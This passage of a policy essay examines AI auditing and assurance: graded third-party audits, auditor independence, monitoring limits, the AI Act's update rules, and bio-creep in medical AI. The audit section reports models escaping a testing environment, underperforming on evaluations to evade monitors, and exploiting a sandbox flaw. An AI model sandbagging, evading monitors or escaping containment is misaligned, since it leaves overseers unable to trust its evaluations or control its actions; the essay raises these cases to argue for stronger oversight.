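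Requiring approval before release would make agreed thresholds much more urgent. An official who refused to approve a model would have to explain which result was unacceptable, and the company could reply that officials had approved a competitor's model with a similar result.

### Audits with graded assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to campaign for outside audits. He argues that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The institute's main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

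*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe a model is. At AAL-1, which the paper recommends as the baseline for frontier AI, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if someone is trying to deceive them. A government relying on another country's promise to limit AI would need much stronger evidence than AAL-1 provides, and Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) describe AAL-4 as suitable for verifying treaties.

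A grade of this kind would show how thoroughly outsiders had checked a company's risk claims, which system cards often leave unclear. Two companies might both report a low biological risk, one after a three-week outside test and the other after auditors had inspected its records and computers all year. They would receive different grades, but the assessors in both cases would still need a definition of low risk.

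The proposed audits also cover the whole organisation, including security and the use of models inside the company. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, OpenAI models recently escaped a testing environment and compromised the platform Hugging Face. This supports the broader scope, because a check just before release would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

Besides recognising tests, models may deceive evaluators by deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without detection. Anthropic found no such underperformance when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. An auditor who sees only final scores could not tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding it. Internal records and access to different versions of the model would help, though OpenAI's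 finding suggests that even a model's written reasoning may not reveal the deception.

### Would independent audits work?

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since a copy of a model without safeguards would be valuable to thieves and weapon-makers. Testing can also go wrong. During outside tests, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. OpenAI plans to recommend security controls to its testing partners. Auditors could also work on the company's own protected computers, but they would then depend on the company for their tools. The SecureBio test shows that deep access is possible in at least one field.

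A related objection concerns trade secrets. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER legislation included audits by licensed organisations, and the industry group NetChoice warned that the draft's auditing and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality agreements can reduce this risk, but they also mean that the public sees only a summary. An audit report should therefore at least state what the auditors asked to see and what the company refused to show them.

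There may also be too few qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that one proposed framework would need a private auditing industry "stood up from scratch". It suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers a competitive market of verifiers, according to Capitol Releases. Government assessment seems more practical while there are so few companies, provided that CAISI has enough staff to keep up with releases every few weeks. If it does not, the government must either delay models or approve them after a superficial check.

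Paying auditors is a serious problem in such a small market. If developers choose and pay their auditors, a firm that offends one of five possible clients could lose a fifth of its market. According to TBPN's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. This avoids only part of the conflict of interest, because the credits are also worth money, and someone would still have to pay the firms that carry out the audits.

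The Decoder reports that large customers and insurers could demand audits even without a law. They would have more reason than the developer to want to hear bad news, but the developer could still look for the most lenient auditor that its customers and insurers would accept. A regulator could prevent this by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself. The licensing system in the earlier FRONTIER draft would have given CAISI some control over who qualified as an auditor, but licensed auditors would still have an incentive to please their clients.

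## Can documentation and monitoring replace a standard procedure?

Even an independent auditor needs a standard to judge a system against. Most AI systems have no agreed standard, and some of the disagreements over what it should be may never be resolved. One alternative is to rely on a full record of how the developer built the system, together with regular measurement of how it performs in use.

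### The case for managing without a fixed test

A hospital considering the alarm tool this winter cannot wait for a committee to decide how many false alarms nurses should accept. If the maker discloses its definitions, test methods and results, outside researchers can check its claims. The hospital can also measure the tool's detection rate on its own wards every quarter to see when the tool gets worse.

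A record can also leave open some questions that a standard procedure would have to settle. For example, a standard procedure has to choose one definition of fairness to judge the hiring tool with equal error rates but unequal selection rates, but a record can include both sets of rates and let the employer, the regulator and the rejected applicant draw their own conclusions.

Standards also need to be based on experience. If 50 hospitals kept comparable records for two years, a committee could see which detection rates are achievable and at what point nurses start to ignore the alarms, instead of guessing as it would have to now. Epic's first sepsis model gives the argument some support. The Michigan researchers found its weaknesses without a standard procedure, but only after hospitals had been using it for years.

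### Records of work and records of results

Buijsman, whom Papakonstantinou and colleagues quote, objects that a process-based account covers the steps developers took, "but not what the outcome is of these steps". The maker of the alarm tool could truthfully write that it had checked for bias and consulted doctors, regardless of whether the tool caught 90% or 40% of deteriorating patients.

A natural reply is to require results as well as procedures. The AI Act already requires results in the technical file, so the objection applies fully only to documents that list procedures alone, such as a management system certificate.

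If no standard sets a pass mark, the hospital still has to decide whether the tool's results are good enough. It can compare the tool with what it would replace. Suppose nurses notice 70% of deteriorating patients in time on their own, and 85% with the tool. That is a good reason to use it, even without an agreed threshold. But the hospital must have measured the 70% before it installed the tool, which few buyers are likely to do. And if the tool raised the overall rate but lowered it for patients over 75, someone would still have to decide whether the gain justified the loss.

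A developer also cannot write down every value judgement in a system. *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* lists three places where such judgements enter: how developers formulate the problem, which errors they are prepared to risk, and *specification gaming*, in which a model meets its stated target in a way nobody intended. An honest and careful developer can disclose the first two. But nobody made the choice in specification gaming, so the developer may have nothing to disclose until somebody notices the result.

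### Limits that the provider chooses

Monitoring software can check every day whether a measurement is within its limit, but not whether the limit is sensible. In ETSI's two worked examples, the providers' own teams set the limits. If the alarm tool catches 72% of deteriorating patients, it fails the check with a limit of 75% and passes with a limit of 70%, though it misses the same patients either way. Having an independent body repeat the measurement does not help, since that would only confirm that the result is above the 70% limit.

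Defenders of the approach can answer that a written limit can at least be challenged. If four makers of alarm tools published limits of about 80% and a fifth published 65%, hospitals would ask the fifth for an explanation. This would probably restrain a single lenient provider, but it would do little if all five preferred a low limit or if each defined deterioration differently. And a provider that assesses its own hiring tool under the AI Act records its limits in a technical file that applicants cannot read.

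So someone other than the provider has to approve the limit, but it doesn't have to be a standards committee. The FDA already reviews the limits in the manufacturer's change control plan for each product before it goes on sale. Case-by-case approval can work without a general standard if the regulator has enough expert staff. However, two reviewers may accept different limits for similar products. If the regulator tried to prevent this by following its own precedents, it would gradually create a standard.

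### Harm that comes before the alarm

Monitoring detects a fault in a deployed system only after the fault has begun to affect people. If 50 patients deteriorate each month at a hospital, and the detection rate of its AI tool for spotting them falls from 80% to 70% just after a quarterly check, the tool will miss 15 patients a month instead of 10. Those five extra patients a month add up to 15 by the next check, or 1,500 if the same fault affects 100 such hospitals.

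Providers can reduce these numbers considerably. If the 100 hospitals pooled their results, they would see more than 1,000 deteriorating patients a week, and a fall of ten points would stand out within days. A hospital can also run a new tool silently at first, as researchers in Massachusetts did with Epic's second sepsis model. Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require providers to release a system to more people in stages, keeping safeguards in place and watching for early signs of trouble.

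A staged release works for failures that are fairly common and that people can survive or correct. It is much less likely to reveal rare ones. If a tool serves 1,000 patients without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because a tool with that rate has about a 5% chance of no failures in 1,000 patients (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 patients in a million. Where a single failure could kill many people, as with a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, even the first stage may be too late to discover the problem. For harms of this kind, the evidence has to come before release, and someone has to decide beforehand how much is enough.

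### When an updated system counts as a new one

Documentation and monitoring also depend on knowing which system they describe. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this rule to hypothetical cases. Schnurr wrote it for CERRE, a research centre whose series on the subject had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from clear and light rules on updates.

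In one case, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to decide on promotions as well, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification. The retailer made the change, so it would become the provider in law and have to arrange the new assessment. He finds several other changes harder to classify:

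- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift results between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the supplier provides.
- The supplier replaces the language model inside the software with a newer one.

The answer in such cases depends heavily on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment's scope. The supplier of a hiring tool carries out the first assessment itself, so it chooses both the limits and the changes that count as routine, which gives it a second opportunity to be lenient.

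When a modified system is reassessed, the manufacturer can keep the tests and documents for anything the modification does not affect, according to the European Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites. That weakens the complaint that reassessment is too expensive to require often. The Commission's *Article 96* page says it must write guidelines on substantial modification, but it had not published them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He recommends listing examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the lists that already exist for medical device software.

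Another of his cases is harder for the law to handle. A hospital uses several AI systems from different suppliers. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System C, which watches for deterioration on the ward, uses that estimate to set its alarm level. A's supplier releases an update that it had planned and declared, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But C's supplier validated C with A's old scores, so C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so the reassessment rule does not apply, and the documentation for both could be in order. A hospital that monitored C's detection rate could still notice any decline.

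### A philosophical test of sameness

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) treats the legal question as a version of the old philosophical question of what makes something the same thing over time. In his example, an emergency department uses AI to classify patients as high or low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out among older people. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its decisions, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. Many doctors disagree, partly because the new explanations are useless to them.

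Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if three things do:

- **Its function:** here, sorting patients by priority.
- **Its *trustworthiness profile*:** the set of requirements that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and useful explanations.
- **Its *trustworthiness level*:** how well it meets those requirements overall.

The emergency system fails the test because its profile changed, unless the provider had specified those changes in advance. To avoid a reassessment after every small fluctuation, Ferrario divides the level into a few broad bands, or plateaus, and would consider a new assessment when a system moves from one band to another.

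Ferrario's test has an advantage over the Act's definition, which requires a change to the system. Under the test, drift alone could push the alarm tool into a lower band and call for a reassessment, even if nobody had changed the code. Taken literally, though, the test would also make the tool a new system when it moved into a higher band, and a regulator would be unlikely to want to discourage that.

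The larger difficulty is that the combined level could hide a loss of fairness if accuracy improved. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one property could be tolerable if others stayed high. He would have providers declare and justify how they weight the properties, and does not assume universal weights. This would make the choice visible, but a provider could still pick weights that keep its system in the top band.

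He also points out that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. The provider in his example has licensed its product to twelve hospitals. If each hospital's engineers had adjusted their own copy, a fault in one copy might not be present in the others, and it would be unclear whether one hospital's monitoring results applied to another.

### Small updates that add up

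A series of updates can make a system much worse even if each one passes a reasonable check. Drug researchers call a similar problem *bio-creep*, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer that repeatedly proposed updates to a medical AI system. An update was acceptable if it raised sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) or specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) and lowered neither by more than five percentage points. Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates left both measures lower.

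| Rule for approving an update | Average number of versions approved, including the original | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, under a stricter limit on errors | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

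Comparing each update only with its predecessor led to a loss of about seven points on both measures. Comparing each update with the original also failed in another simulation, in which the proposed versions first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. Under that rule, the final version scored about 75% on both measures, compared with 70% for the original and 80% under the strictest rule, so half of the improvement was lost.

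Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to produce bio-creep, so it shows that the problem can occur, not how often. The protection also depends on patients and data staying much the same, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods of this kind lose their guarantee when they do not. Patients and data do change in hospitals, which is the reason for monitoring.

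A fixed requirement offers simpler protection. If every version of the alarm tool must catch 80% of deteriorating patients in a sufficiently large test, a long series of updates is unlikely to take it far below 80%, whatever the previous version achieved. Feng and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a comprehensive expert review every couple of years, with automatic checks approving updates in between. Monitoring would then be used between full assessments without replacing them.

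### What could supply the missing judgement

Three proposals would add to documentation and monitoring what the objections show to be missing.

| Proposal | Objection it meets best | Main cost | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standards with thresholds for each sector | The provider chooses a lenient limit | Experts and test data for every kind of use | Yes, for narrow functions such as automatic braking, but not for most high-risk AI |
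| Assurance cases | Records list work without showing that the result is good | Skilled time to write, attack and update each argument | Yes, in aviation; for AI, the Fraunhofer catalogue has a similar step |
| Independent certification of outcomes | Good records and test scores may bring people no benefit | Large, slow studies of real use | Not in full |

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the tests and that a *profile* for each sector set the thresholds. A profile for clinical software might set minimum sensitivity and specificity both for wards where patients often deteriorate and for wards where they rarely do, and require the software's predicted probabilities to be realistic for every patient group. A railway profile could use the same tests with different thresholds, so laboratories would not need new tools for each sector.

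This is the most direct answer to lenient limits, because the provider no longer sets them. It also applies before release, which helps with severe harms to the extent that tests can reveal them. The scheme would be expensive because it needs so many profiles. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses covers eight areas, each with several kinds of system, and every profile would need its own experts to debate how much a missed case should count. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that the health and digital technology authorities might each assume the other was checking something. They report no trial of their proposed scheme.

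An **assurance case** is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the risk that remains. For the alarm tool, the main claim might be that it is safe to use on adult wards. Narrower claims would support it: that the tool catches at least 80% of deteriorating patients, that a nurse reaches the bedside within ten minutes, and that staff notice at once if the blood pressure readings stop. Each would need its own evidence. An assessor might find that the maker had timed the nurses only during the day, so nothing supported the ten-minute claim at night. That gap would be easy to miss in an ordinary folder of test reports.

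Bisconti and Galisai want the provider to revise the case whenever it retrains the model or the conditions of use change, and to decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. They concede that assessors can't properly challenge such arguments without a common template and vocabulary, which will take time to develop.

An assurance case does not make the people who write it want to find faults. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry later found that the engineers' safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. An assurance case therefore needs an independent critic with enough time to challenge it. The method also leaves the provider to propose the 80% figure, unless a sector profile supplies it.

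Papakonstantinou and colleagues go further and propose a certificate whose higher tiers would require proof that a system helps people. They compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, and found that none requires evidence of benefit.

Such evidence requires a very large trial. Suppose 2% of patients on ordinary wards die, and the alarm tool would prevent one death in ten, lowering the rate to 1.8%. Researchers would need about 73,000 patients with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if they assigned whole wards to the tool instead of individual patients. By contrast, a few hundred deteriorating patients are enough for a fair estimate of the detection rate. Measures such as how quickly patients receive treatment need fewer patients than deaths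 do, but a certifier who relies on them moves back towards measuring outputs and hoping that benefits follow.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues are encouraged by standards in other fields. The green building label LEED awards points in several categories and has four levels, so a building need not be perfect in any one category. That flexibility is attractive for energy and water, but points for transparency should not make up for patients the alarm tool misses. Each tier would therefore need minimums, and someone would have to choose them. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data, is a more useful precedent. It spread without a law because large customers began to require it of suppliers. Hospitals and public agencies could do the same, although Papakonstantinou and colleagues admit that many buyers care more about price, speed or brand.

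The closest thing to a trial is in Connecticut, where the governor signed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. They will assess whether AI systems meet state-defined safety and governance objectives, so the pilot may show whether independent verification is practical, but not whether anyone can certify benefit at a reasonable price. Certifiers of benefit would also have to keep up with updates. If a study of the alarm tool took two years and the maker retrained the model every six months, the certificate would describe a version no hospital still used, and the certifier would have to decide whether the current version was still the same system.
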